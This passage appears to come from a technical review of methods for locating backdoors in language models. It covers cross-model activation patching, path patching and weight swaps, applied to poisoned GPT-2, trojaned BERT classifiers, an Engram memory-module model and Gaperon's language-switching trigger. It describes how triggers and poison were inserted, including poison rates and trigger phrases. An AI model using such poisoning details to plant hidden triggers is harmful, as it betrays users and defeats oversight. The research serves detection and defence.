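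Swapping weights is expensive at this level of detail. Testing the neurons of a 3-billion-parameter model one by one took Sun and colleagues about 25 hours, and a 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days. They therefore estimate each swap from gradients:

estimated effect = sum over the component's weights of (change in weight × sensitivity of the score to that weight)

The estimate takes under half a minute on either model. On the smaller model, 80 per cent of the estimate's top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact swaps, but on the larger one only 49 per cent did. The estimate can therefore produce a shortlist, which the experimenter still has to test with exact swaps.

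Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on synthetic articles about film casts, such as which actors appeared together in an invented film. They then ran each original model with the fine-tuned weights swapped in only at chosen token positions. Swapping them in at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly restored the fine-tuned model's performance, while swapping them in everywhere else left accuracy near zero. In some models and sentence templates, the two positions were redundant, meaning either was enough for good performance. In others they were serial, meaning the model needed both, even though the facts were of the same kind.

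They also used a control similar to a clean twin, a model trained on text of the same form but without the tested facts. The fine-tuned attention layers could come from this control, but the feed-forward layers near the output had to come from the model trained on the facts. For a backdoor, a clean twin could similarly separate the effects of general adaptation from those of the trigger.

### Patching a single path

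Path patching, which Prakash and colleagues used within one model, also works between two. To test the connection from the early head to the late MLP, the experimenter runs the clean model and changes only the MLP's input:

MLP input = clean model's residual stream − clean head's output + backdoored head's output

To test the direct connection between a head and a later MLP, the experimenter gives the clean model's MLP the backdoored head's output, while every other component still receives the clean head's output. If components between the two carry part of the signal, the experimenter also needs to patch the paths through them. The experimenter can also do the reverse and give the backdoored model's MLP the clean head's output.

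| Patch on the path from head to MLP | Shared MLP | New MLP | MLP recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored head's output, in the clean model | +6 | −2 | −2 |
| Clean head's output, in the backdoored model | −2 | −2 | +6 |

Again, each column has a different pair of results. If patching in the clean head's output removes the payload, the MLP received the decision from the head. If the margin stays at +6, the MLP did not depend on the head.

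In this toy model, patching the whole head would give the same numbers, because the head affects the output only through the MLP. Real heads usually affect the output through several routes. Suppose the head adds 3u to the margin directly and the shared MLP adds another 5u. Copying the head's whole output into the clean model still gives +6, but patching only the path to the MLP gives +3, and patching only the direct path gives +1. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to separate such routes. Ordinary patches give the same result whether a later component carries the whole signal or only strengthens a signal that also reaches the output directly.

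*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the idea to testing hypotheses about whole sets of paths. The experimenter claims that only certain paths matter, then measures how closely a network restricted to those paths behaves like the original. For a backdoor, the claim would be that the backdoored model still produces the payload when the experimenter replaces the activations on all other paths with the clean model's.

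A similar recombination works inside a component that multiplies two quantities. The memory module in *BadEngram* multiplies a learned value by a gate between 0 and 1. Fogel and colleagues kept the backdoored model's memory table and combined the gates from one model with the values from the other. The ASR was 95.1 per cent with clean gates and backdoored values, and 8.9 per cent with backdoored gates and clean values, so the values carried most of the payload.

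### A procedure

An experimenter with a backdoored model, a clean reference model and a known trigger can start with coarse patches and move to finer ones, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise for patching in general.

1. **Check the untriggered inputs.** Run both models with and without the trigger and compute the backdoor effect. If the two models already differ a lot without the trigger, the reference is a poor one, and every later result will include that difference. Next, patch a model into itself on the same input. Loos and Eberle point out that this must change nothing, so any movement in the margin means there is a bug in the code. From here on, repeat every patch on untriggered text and read some of the outputs. When Loos and Eberle copied the base model's whole cache, including the answer tokens, into models fine-tuned on a parsing task, 17 to 41 per cent of the answers collapsed into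 repetition. A score that only counts whether the behaviour is absent would treat those answers as successful removals.

2. **Sweep whole layers in both directions.** Copy the residual stream at all positions and plot the two margins against L. For a 12-layer model this takes 22 patched runs for each prompt, plus the end points, whose values the experimenter knows in advance and can use as another check on the code. The layers at which the curves move are the ones to examine more closely. If one curve moves at layer 3 and the other at layer 9, the layers in between matter too, because something there has to carry the signal.

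3. **Sweep positions.** At those layers, copy the residual stream at one token position at a time. The end points are no longer fixed. After the last layer, only the final position can have any effect. An effect that starts at the trigger's tokens and later appears at the final position shows roughly where attention heads move the signal. Some behaviours depend on several positions together, and for these a growing patch is more useful. Loos and Eberle patched the first k tokens of the cache, increased k step by step, and scored how close the patched model's predictions were to each reference:

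 closeness to fine-tuned model = distance from base / (distance from base + distance from fine-tuned)

The distances are average KL divergences, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score runs from 0 for the base model to 1 for the fine-tuned one, but 0.5 can mean either that the patched model is halfway between them or that it is equally far from both without lying between them.

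4. **Patch heads and MLPs.** Test each one at the layers and positions that remain, in both directions, and keep every component that matters in either. Necessity tests find the parts of a serial backdoor, and sufficiency tests find the parts of a redundant one. For the strongest candidates, use weight swaps or path patches to separate the components that make the decision from those that pass it on. A within-model patch between real and fake triggers, like those of Lasnier and colleagues, gives a useful second opinion. A component that matters between the two models but not between the two triggers probably belongs to their general difference.

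5. **Test groups.** Copy all the candidates together, first into the clean model and then into the backdoored one. In the new-MLP case, swapping either the head's or the MLP's weights into the clean model leaves the margin at −2, while swapping both raises it to +6. Sun and colleagues saw a similar collective effect when they disabled early neurons in an instruction-tuned model. Performance collapsed abruptly after they had removed a fairly small set, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. The experimenter should also do the reverse test that Nief and colleagues used and copy everything except the group. If the payload still appears in the clean model, the group has missed a route.

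*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that recovery can exceed 100 per cent or fall below zero, because a patch can overshoot the donor or push the output in the opposite direction. It recommends trying the patch on new families of prompts and patching unrelated states as a control. A group of 20 heads therefore needs to be compared with other groups of 20 heads from the same layers. The size of the group also matters. By Heimersheim and Nanda's standard, recovering 80 per cent of a behaviour with 1 per cent of the components is more impressive than recovering 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

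## A trigger for toxic text in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, made one of the first attempts to locate a backdoor inside a language model. They trained models to produce toxic text after a trigger, then looked for the attention layers or MLPs responsible. Although they had unpoisoned versions of these models, they searched within one model and did not copy activations between the unpoisoned and backdoored versions.

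### The two backdoored models

The larger model is GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, 24 layers and 16 attention heads in each layer. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned the public version for three passes over a set of paragraphs from books, and poisoned 3 per cent of the samples. In each poisoned paragraph, they inserted a three-word phrase, such as "albert and james", somewhere in the first two sentences and replaced a sentence shortly after it with a highly toxic comment from another dataset.

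Lamparth and Reuel use a separate classifier to estimate the probability that each output is toxic. Their ASR is the average of these probabilities over 100 to 150 short prompts with the trigger, rather than a share of prompts. The backdoored GPT-2 Medium scores 0.29, compared with 0.03 on harmless prompts, so this backdoor is much weaker than Khilar's, whose ASR was near 100 per cent. Lamparth and Reuel acknowledge that they did not study stronger backdoors.

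The smaller model is a toy with 338,000 parameters, three layers and four heads per layer. The researchers first trained it on strings of words with no grammar. All the words in a string have the same sentiment, so the model learned to follow a positive word with more positive words. One version of this data has positive and negative words, and the other also has neutral ones. They then fine-tuned the model on data in which 3 per cent of the strings turn negative after one positive trigger word, such as "love".

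The toy model's score is the share of negative words among the ten with the highest logits. After an ordinary positive word followed by the trigger, the score is 0.35 in the two-sentiment version and 0.23 in the three-sentiment version. When another ordinary positive word replaces the trigger, the score is 0.01 in both. The trigger also appears in ordinary positive strings in the training data, so even a well-trained model would often predict positive words after it.

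### Four ways to locate the backdoor

Lamparth and Reuel used four methods on the toy models:

- **Mean ablation** replaces a layer's output with its average over other prompts, which removes whatever the layer would have computed from this one. They averaged over word pairs without the trigger.
- **The logit lens** multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the network ended there, to see which words the vector favours.
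- **Causal patching** is their name for activation patching within one model. They ran the model on a pair that included the trigger and replaced one layer's output with its average over pairs of ordinary positive words.
- **Freezing** keeps some of the weights at their unpoisoned values during the poisoned fine-tuning, to see whether a backdoor can still form.

The first three give these scores for the three-sentiment toy, whose unaltered score is 0.23:

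| Layer | Score after mean ablation | Logit lens on the layer's own output | Score after causal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.54, by head | 0.00 |
| MLP 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Attention 2 | 0.63 | 0.06 for each head | 0.00 |
| MLP 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention 3 | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.40, by head | 0.00 |
| MLP 3 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

Removing any one of the three MLPs ends the behaviour, as it does in the two-sentiment toy model. The first and third MLPs also directly push the output towards negative words. Lamparth and Reuel conclude from this that MLPs matter most to the backdoor.

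Some of the results do not fit that conclusion neatly. Removing the first attention layer also brings the score to 0.00. The second MLP's output favours only positive words, yet the behaviour disappears without it, so it must either contribute indirectly or do ordinary work that the rest of the network needs. When Lamparth and Reuel applied the logit lens to the residual stream, the score was 0.00 after the second MLP and 0.21 after the third attention layer. Most of the final 0.23 therefore appears at the third attention layer, although removing that layer raises the score.

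Causal patching did not distinguish between the layers, because nearly every patch removed nearly all the negative words. Lamparth and Reuel call the result inconclusive and suspect that the inserted activations disrupted the model too much. That is plausible, since the activations were averaged over many prompts and no single prompt produces that average. But the layers may also work in series, as in the case above, so that each one is necessary. A necessity test would then correctly show a total loss at every layer, and it would not rank them.

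The score makes this worse because, at 0.23, only two or three of the top ten words are negative, and a modest drop in their logits can push all of them off the list. A logit difference would have measured how much each patch changed the model's output.

The second attention layer's score depended heavily on the replacement. It rose to 0.63 with one average and fell to 0.00 with another, though both averages came from the same model. Half of the pairs in the first average end in a negative word, compared with none in the second. The first average may therefore have added negativity of its own, in which case neither figure is a simple measure of the layer's role in the backdoor.

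The freezing experiments are the closest that Lamparth and Reuel come to using a clean reference for the toy model. A backdoor could form even with the MLPs frozen, but it took more training. The best backdoors formed when the MLPs were free to change, especially when training could change only the embeddings and the first MLP. The attention layers could keep their weights from the unpoisoned model. This fits the observation that, after the first MLP, the trigger's vectors form a separate cluster from those of other positive words. The toy model can apparently recognise its one-word trigger almost immediately. But freezing shows only where a backdoor can form, and unrestricted training may have put it somewhere else.

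For GPT-2 Medium, they located the backdoor by mean ablation alone and report the first eight layers. The unaltered ASR is 0.29.

| Layer | ASR without attention | ASR without MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Removing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 cuts the ASR to between 0.13 and 0.19. With so few prompts, chance alone could move these averages by about 0.04 if most outputs score near 0 or 1. The drops for these four MLPs are probably real, but their order is not reliable, and most of the attention figures are indistinguishable from no effect. The 0.00 for the first MLP is hard to interpret because a model without it may be unable to write normal text.

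These four MLPs are between 8 and 25 per cent of the way through the network. Lasnier and colleagues later used within-model patches to find the Gaperon trigger's representation at almost the same depth, 7.5 to 25 per cent.

### Replacing an MLP with a small matrix

Lamparth and Reuel wanted to know how simple the backdoor computation is, so they tried to rebuild it by hand. Their method, principal component projection (PCP) ablation, replaces a whole MLP or attention layer with one small matrix. It has three steps:

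1. Run the model on a set of prompts, including some with the trigger, and store the layer's outputs.
2. Subtract the average and find the principal components, which are the directions along which the outputs vary most. Keep the first r of them as vectors a(1) to a(r), each of length 1.
3. Replace the layer with a function that measures how far its input h extends along each direction and returns a multiple of that amount in the same direction:

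f(h) = σ(1) (a(1) · h) a(1) + … + σ(r) (a(r) · h) a(r)

The σ values are scaling factors that the experimenter sets. Suppose a(1) points from the cluster of positive words towards the cluster of negative ones, and σ(1) is 1.5. A vector that extends 2 units along a(1) moves 3 more units in that direction, and a vector that extends −2 units moves 3 units the other way. A negative σ(1) would reverse both shifts.

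The replacement has r(1 + d) parameters, where d is the length of the vectors. With r = 2, this reduces an MLP from 33,088 parameters to 130 in the toy model, and from about 8.4 million to 2,050 in GPT-2 Medium.

In the three-sentiment toy model, replacing the first MLP, the third or both gave a score of 0.23 or 0.24 after the trigger, almost exactly the original. Mean ablation of either MLP had given 0.00, so the small matrix restored the behaviour. However, Lamparth and Reuel had tuned the scaling factors to reproduce these scores, so the close match is less impressive. Replacing the first MLP also raised the validation loss, the error on held-out text, from 5.50 to 6.21, while replacing the third did not.

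Changing the scaling factors afterwards gives better evidence. In the two-sentiment toy model, multiplying the single factor by 0.6 removed the behaviour, and multiplying it by 1.1 raised the score from 0.35 to 0.42. Neither change affected the scores for prompts without the trigger. In the three-sentiment toy model, reversing the sign of one factor made the model predict negative words almost only after the trigger, and hardly ever after ordinary negative words. One or two directions in the first MLP's output therefore control much of the backdoor in these toy models.

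The method worked less well on GPT-2 Medium, where they replaced the MLPs in layers 2 and 3:

| Model | Change to the two MLPs | ASR | Toxicity on harmless prompts | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | None | 0.29 | 0.03 | 3.25 |
| Backdoored | Mean ablation | 0.12 | 0.01 | 3.34 |
| Backdoored | PCP, tuned to restore | 0.19 | 0.01 | 3.35 |
| Backdoored | PCP, tuned to remove | 0.07 | 0.01 | 3.34 |
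| Unpoisoned | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.35 |
| Unpoisoned | Mean ablation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.43 |
| Unpoisoned | PCP, tuned to insert | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.44 |

The restoring matrices recovered 0.07 of the 0.17 in ASR that mean ablation had removed, and Lamparth and Reuel could not raise the ASR above 0.19. When tuned to weaken the backdoor instead, the matrices reduced it more than mean ablation did but did not eliminate it. At least part of the backdoor must therefore depend on other layers.

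The last row comes closest in the study to a sufficiency test in a clean model. Lamparth and Reuel rightly call the result a weak backdoor, since its ASR of 0.03 is no higher than the backdoored model's toxicity on harmless prompts. They had not edited the embeddings of the trigger words, which may partly explain the low ASR. The test also inserted a hand-tuned substitute for the outputs of those MLPs, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether the real outputs would have been sufficient.

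### What a patch from the original GPT-2 would test

Mean ablation removes all of an MLP's information about the prompt, but to study a backdoor it is better to remove only what the poisoned training added. Cross-model patching comes closer to doing this. The experimenter runs the original GPT-2 Medium and the backdoored one on the same prompt containing "albert and james", then replaces the third MLP's output in the backdoored model with the output from the original. The replacement still reflects every word of the prompt, but it comes from a model in which the phrase is not a trigger.

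Mean ablation of that MLP cut the ASR from 0.29 to 0.13. If the cross-model patch left the ASR near 0.29, the backdoor would depend on computation that the MLP also does in the original model. If the patch cut it by a similar amount, the fine-tuning must have changed the MLP's output on triggered text, either through the MLP's own weights or through something upstream. Copying the MLP's output from the backdoored model into the original GPT-2 would then test whether that output is enough to make the original model toxic, with no scaling factors to tune.

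The same comparison could explain why the behaviour needs the toy model's first attention layer even though training need not change that layer. The experiment should put the unpoisoned layer's weights into the backdoored model instead of copying the layer's output, because the output depends on the trigger's embedding, which training probably changed. If the backdoor still works after the swap, the layer does the same job in both models.

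A cross-model patch would also avoid the averaged activations that made causal patching hard to interpret, although mixing two models can disturb the recipient model in other ways.

The original GPT-2 Medium is an imperfect reference. Its loss on the poisoned dataset fell from 4.28 to 3.25 with fine-tuning, and since 97 per cent of that data is ordinary book text, much of the improvement presumably has nothing to do with the trigger. A clean twin, fine-tuned for three passes on the same paragraphs without the poison, would remove most of that unrelated difference and take little compute to train at this size. Lamparth and Reuel did not compare their models with either reference, and no one appears to have published such a comparison since.

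### Attention heads in backdoored BERT classifiers

In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) compared clean and backdoored versions of BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole text at once, and found the clearest differences in attention heads. They trained hundreds of classifiers to label reviews as positive or negative. In the backdoored ones, a trigger such as "entirely" flips the label.

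They looked for heads in which most tokens give their largest attention weight to the same token, such as "brilliant" in a film review. When they inserted the trigger, many of these heads in the backdoored models switched to it. On IMDB film reviews, 79 per cent of backdoored models had at least one head that switched from a sentiment word to the trigger, against 10 per cent of clean models. For heads that normally focus on punctuation or on BERT's special marker tokens, the figures were 86 and 1 per cent. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) reports a similar gap, with trigger-focused heads in about 94 per cent of 95 backdoored models and none of 94 clean ones.

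A difference in attention patterns can't show by itself that the heads cause the wrong label. Lyu and colleagues therefore also disabled the heads that switched in the backdoored models, without copying anything from the clean ones. Lyu (2025) reports in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* that this raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 22 to 32 percentage points across four datasets, and that the heads in the last three of BERT's 12 layers had the largest effect. On IMDB, accuracy rose by 31 points, but roughly two thirds of triggered reviews still got the wrong label, down from about 97 per cent.

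The BERT and GPT-2 results may be compatible. A head's attention depends on the vectors it reads, so a head whose own parameters haven't changed can still start attending to the trigger if an earlier MLP or a changed embedding alters the trigger's vector. The early MLPs might therefore recognise the trigger, and the late heads carry the result to the classifier. But no one has shown this mechanism in a single model, and the two lines of work differ in architecture, task and method.

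Attention heads can matter in generative models too. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues traced backdoors in fine-tuned large language models to a small set of heads. Disabling about 3 per cent of all heads cut the ASR by more than 90 per cent.

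## A backdoor confined to a memory module

Lamparth and Reuel had to search a whole network for their backdoor, because fine-tuning could have changed any layer. Fogel and colleagues built an easier case, a small backdoored model that differs from its clean reference only in its memory modules. They knew in advance where the backdoor was, so they could use patches between the two models to find out what each step inside the modules contributes.

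### What the module computes

The module follows Engram, a design that Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduced for large language models in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. An ordinary transformer needs several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" names one person. Engram instead looks up short phrases in a large table of learned numbers. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory in a 27-billion-parameter model, the model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension.

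At each token position, the version in the small model does the following:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. A hash function, which is a fixed formula that turns any sequence into a row number, converts each group into an address in a table. Each group goes through two hash functions, so two phrases that share one row seldom share both. This gives four rows of 32 numbers, which the module joins into one vector, e.
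2. A learned matrix W_o converts e into a value, a vector of the same length as the residual stream.
3. Another learned matrix W_k converts e into a key. The module compares the key with the residual stream h at that position to compute the gate, a number between 0 and 1.
4. The module multiplies the value by the gate and adds the result to the residual stream, along with a short convolution, which mixes in gated values from a few earlier positions.

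Without the convolution, the calculation is

gate = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_k e) / √d)

output = gate × W_o e

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and d is the number of entries in the residual stream vector, which is 256 in this model.

The addresses depend only on the input tokens. The gate also depends on the residual stream, which carries information from the rest of the input. Since e appears in both formulas, changing one row of the table can change the value, the gate or both. Knowing which rows differ between two models therefore doesn't show how those rows produce the payload.

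### Two models that differ by 2 per cent

The model has four layers, each with a memory module in front of its attention heads. It reads a sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 and assigns the sequence to one of five classes. The correct class depends only on the first token and is the remainder when that token's number is divided by five. The trigger is a fixed sequence of six tokens that never occur in the ordinary data, placed at positions 24 to 29. The payload is the answer "class 3".

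Fogel and colleagues made three backdoored versions of one clean model, using different random seeds, and tested each on 2,000 triggered inputs whose correct class was not 3. On average, the backdoored models answer "class 3" on 96.60 per cent of these inputs and on 0.10 per cent of the same inputs without the trigger. The clean model never answers "class 3" on either set. The backdoor effect from the four runs is therefore (96.60 − 0.10) − (0 − 0), or 96.5 percentage points. The general difference between the models, measured without the trigger, is only 0.10 points.

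An element-by-element comparison of the two models' parameters found changes in 72 table rows and in 270,336 weights that compute the gates, values and convolutions. Together these are about 2 per cent of the 14.2 million parameters. The trigger addresses exactly these 72 rows, because its six tokens contain five pairs and four triples, and each of these nine groups has two rows in each of the four layers.

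### Replacing one quantity at a time

Fogel and colleagues kept the trigger in the input and replaced one part of the module's calculation at a time with a "clean" version. "Clean" sometimes refers to the clean model and sometimes to the input without the trigger. In the table below, B stands for the backdoored model and C for the clean one. The row for clean outputs applies only at the trigger's positions and the few after them that the convolution reaches.

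| Intervention on the backdoored model | Addresses from | Table | Gate weights | Value weights | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Triggered input | B | B | B | 96.60% |
| Matched-clean addresses | Untriggered input | B | B | B | 0.13% |
| Clean retrieved values | Triggered input | C | B | B | 0.15% |
| Gates closed | Triggered input | B | Gate set to 0 | B | 0.32% |
| Clean memory outputs | Triggered input | C | C | C | 0.08% |
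| Clean gates | Triggered input | B | C | B | 95.07% |
| Clean values | Triggered input | B | B | C | 8.90% |

The address swap is a within-model patch. The backdoored model's module receives the row numbers for the untriggered version of the input, while the rest of the network still receives the trigger. The ASR falls to 0.13 per cent, about the same as with no trigger, which shows that the module needs the lookup to detect the trigger. It could have learned to detect the trigger through its gate instead, because training had changed the gate's weights and the gate depends on the residual stream, which still contains the trigger's tokens.

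The cross-model patch replaces the retrieved values. The triggered input still determines the addresses, but the module reads the clean model's rows there instead of the backdoored ones. The changed weights can't produce the payload from clean rows, and the attack success rate falls to 0.15 per cent.

Fogel and colleagues also exchanged the table and the other memory weights as whole blocks:

| Table | Gate, value and convolution weights | ASR |
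|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.00% |
| Backdoored | Clean | 0.85% |
| Clean | Backdoored | 0.10% |
| Backdoored | Backdoored | 96.60% |

In these models, neither block works without the other, which is the pattern of a serial backdoor. Not every backdoor in this kind of memory follows it. When Fogel and colleagues trained another set of models with the whole table frozen, the ASR still reached 90.33 per cent, because the weights had learned to turn the trigger's clean rows into the payload. A necessity test can therefore show that one trained model depends on its altered rows, but an attacker could build a backdoor without altering any rows.

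Fogel and colleagues set the gates to zero at the trigger's positions, which requires no donor, and the ASR fell to 0.32 per cent. This confirms that the payload passes through the gated output at those positions. It is weaker evidence about the gate than it seems, because a zero gate removes whatever the module would have written there. The intervention would have the same effect if training had changed only the values.

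### Swapping the module's output

Swapping the memory outputs is a cross-model patch in which the clean model's module runs inside the backdoored model, on the same tokens and the backdoored model's current residual stream. An activation stored from the clean model would also carry the effects of that model's earlier layers. The swap changes only the module's parameters, so it is closer to the weight patching of Sun and colleagues.

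Using the clean module at the trigger's positions in the backdoored model almost eliminates the payload. Using the backdoored module at those positions in the clean model gives 70.78 per cent, a recovery of 73 per cent. The three models range from 61 to 81 per cent. The module's output at the trigger's positions is therefore sufficient for most of the behaviour. The rest must depend on its output elsewhere in the sequence, where the backdoored weights also apply.

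Swapping the memory module's outputs at every position and in every layer moves the payload completely, giving an ASR of 96.60 per cent in the clean model and 0.00 per cent in the backdoored one. This result is guaranteed because the two models differ only in the memory module, so swapping all of its outputs turns one model into the other. Similarly, a whole-layer sweep must end at the donor's margin.

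The figures match the donor's exactly for all three seeds, and Fogel and colleagues treat them as a check that the backdoor is confined to the module and that the patching code works. The partial swaps, unlike these figures, give evidence about how the backdoor works, because their results depend on what each part of the module does.

Swapping in the clean outputs near the trigger one layer at a time is also informative:

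| Layer with clean memory outputs | ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% |
| 2 | 94.30% |
| 3 | 95.87% |
| 4 | 96.40% |

The backdoor depends almost entirely on the first memory module, although training changed the modules in all four layers. The later modules could still make small contributions that compensate for each other, which testing one layer at a time would miss.

### Gates and values

The last two rows of the intervention table belong to a set of four combinations, all with the backdoored table:

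| | Backdoored value weights | Clean value weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Backdoored gate weights** | 96.60% | 8.90% |
| **Clean gate weights** | 95.07% | 7.42% |

Changing the value weights moves the ASR by about 88 points whichever gate weights are in place. Changing the gate weights moves it by about 1.5 points with either set of value weights, though the margin may fall by more than the ASR reflects. So the lookup selects the altered rows, the value weights turn them into most of the payload, and the gate passes the result into the residual stream, needing little change to its own weights.

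The 8.90 per cent is the average of 18.30, 4.55 and 3.85, so one of the three models kept noticeably more of the backdoor than the others. Some of the remaining backdoor probably comes from the convolution, which still has its backdoored weights in all four combinations. Replacing only the convolution's weights with clean ones leaves 83.2 per cent.

"Clean gates" here means the clean model's gate weights applied to the backdoored rows. The resulting gates differ from those the clean model would compute on the same input, because a changed row can open the gate even if the gate's weights stay the same. The 95.07 per cent therefore doesn't show whether the gate helps recognise the trigger. The gates' sizes are better evidence. At the trigger's positions, the clean model's average gate is about 0.57, already more than half open, and the averages in the three backdoored models are about 0.68,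 0.52 and 0.55. Because training raised the average in one model and lowered it in two, Fogel and colleagues conclude that the gate is not the trigger detector.

### How much of the trigger the lookup needs

If the lookup recognises the trigger, the backdoor should depend on pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, not on individual tokens. Fogel and colleagues tested this by altering the trigger, without patching. The ASR stayed at 94 to 95 per cent when they moved the whole sequence left or right, but fell to about 0.1 per cent when they reversed or scrambled the same six tokens.

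They also tried using only the start of the trigger. The middle column here counts how many of the trigger's nine pairs and triples each prefix contains:

| Tokens kept | Pairs and triples kept | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.03% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.08% |
| 4 | 5 | 11.68% |
| 5 | 7 | 79.75% |
| 6 | 9 | 96.60% |

The ASR rises steeply between five and seven groups, so the model needs most of the altered rows but not all of them. No single row can recognise the trigger on its own, because many phrases share each row. In a check on 20,000 ordinary inputs to one of the models, 42 per cent used at least one of the 72 altered rows, but such accidental hits almost never produce "class 3". Recognition seems to happen when enough altered rows contribute at once, which means that the lookup selects the evidence for the trigger and later computation adds it up.

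Giving the module the untriggered addresses removes all the altered rows together, so the address swap can't show how many of them the backdoor needs or which matter most. Swapping the rows one group at a time would show both.

### The same module in other models

*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) provides a harmless comparison in larger models. Li trained four language models with Engram modules, the largest with 1.22 billion parameters, then taught them facts about individual users by editing only the table rows that a phrase addresses. The phrase works like a trigger and the fact like a payload. After an edit for "My favorite spice is", for example, the model should complete the phrase with that user's answer.

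Two of the three roles look the same as in the backdoored model. The lookup determines where an edit has an effect. Across 16 facts, Li found no change in the residual stream at any position outside the phrase. The value determines what the edit adds. The change in the stream points almost exactly along the new row's value, with a cosine similarity of 0.999.

The gate behaves differently. In Li's largest model, the gate was nearly closed at the phrase before the edit, at about 0.02, and the new row opened it to 0.99, although the gate's weights had not changed. If the recombination test were repeated on this model with the original gate weights and the edited row, the gate would still open and would seem to have played no part in the change. Copying the gate's output from the original model would give the opposite result, because a gate of 0.02 would block almost the whole value. A report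 that "clean gates" leave a backdoor intact therefore needs to state whether the experimenter swapped the gate's weights or its output.

The most effective depth also differs. In Li's largest model, edits gave perfect recall at a late module but only 25 per cent at an early one, whereas in the backdoored classifier the earliest module matters most. This may be because Li's models have to produce the answer immediately after the phrase, so a late module can write it almost directly to the output. The classifier's trigger is in the middle of the sequence, and later layers may need to process the payload before it affects the class.

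There is also evidence that an Engram module need not act as a selective memory. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built the module into a model that generates images token by token. When they fed the lookup tokens from other images, the model's predictions shifted by almost the same amount whether those images were of the same class (KL divergence 0.215) or a different class (0.216). Replacing the table with random noise shifted them by 4.03. A constant gate of 0.10 also gave slightly better images than the learned gate. Wang and colleagues conclude that the module acts mostly as an extra pathway through the network, and that the particular rows it retrieves matter little.

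This doesn't contradict the backdoor results, since an attacker can make particular rows important even if ordinary training did not. But it means a module's design doesn't determine how a given model uses it, so each model needs its own swaps.

### What made this case easy

Fogel and colleagues sensibly restrict their causal claims to the small model. It has four layers, and its task depends on one token. The trigger's tokens never appear in ordinary data, so the module doesn't need to distinguish the trigger from similar text. All three backdoored models come from the same clean model, so their close agreement doesn't show that starting from another clean model would give the same result.

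Comparing the backdoored model's parameters with the clean model's would have been enough to identify the memory modules. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same comparison would show differences in every layer.

Lookup, gate and value are also harder to separate outside an Engram module. Cheng and colleagues mention a common view of MLPs as memories, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second writes the associated information to the residual stream. On that view, one could combine one model's neuron activations with another's output weights, much as Fogel and colleagues combined gates and values. But a neuron's activation depends on everything the earlier layers have written to the stream, so the trigger may already have been recognised upstream. An Engram address depends only on the tokens, so swapping it isolates the lookup.

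## A language-switching trigger planted during pretraining

Fogel and colleagues knew that their two models differed in about 2 per cent of their parameters, all inside the memory modules. Nobody has such a pair for the Gaperon models. Their developers scattered the poison through trillions of tokens of training text, so it could have affected any weight. Two overlapping teams at Inria, the French research institute that built the models, have still traced how the Latin phrase makes the models switch to French. They used only within-model patches, which compare the real trigger with a harmless substitute in the same poisoned model.

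### Looking for an unpoisoned checkpoint

Besides the French trigger, *Gaperon* describes a second one that switches English to German. The developers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each and set the sampling rate so that each model met each sample once, at some point in a run of 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They then tested the finished models on 1,000 newer English documents:

| Model | Layers | Switches to French | Switches to German |
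|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (called 1B in the circuit studies) | 16 | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 32 | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 40 | 99.3% | 99.0% |

A cross-model patch would ideally use a version of these models from before the poisoning, but all the released variants contain the poison. Inria's *Gaperon-8B Checkpoints* offers snapshots of the 8B model at intermediate training steps, but they come from the same run, and the poison is spread throughout it. If the developers spread the French samples evenly, the training data contained one about every 157 million tokens, and 250 of them in about the first 39 billion tokens, or 1 per cent of training.

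That may already be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs barely grows with model and dataset size, and one of its pretraining sets contains only 250. The comparison is rough because that attack had a different payload. Still, a Gaperon snapshot early enough to lack the backdoor would probably be so undertrained that it would differ from the finished model in almost every other way too.

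Pretraining a clean twin would be expensive, since the original 8B run took 164,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

### Fake triggers as the reference

Lasnier and colleagues object to clean-versus-poisoned comparisons, so they prefer to work within one model. They wrote ten fake Latin phrases for each language and chose one at random for each input, so that the quirks of any one phrase would average out. They took 1,000 English passages published after the models' training data, cut each one after 20 to 100 words, and used another model to translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

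They patch from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one. The score is the change in the log probability of the first token of the French continuation:

Δ = log p(first French token, after the patch) − log p(first French token, without it)

For the German trigger, they use the German continuation.

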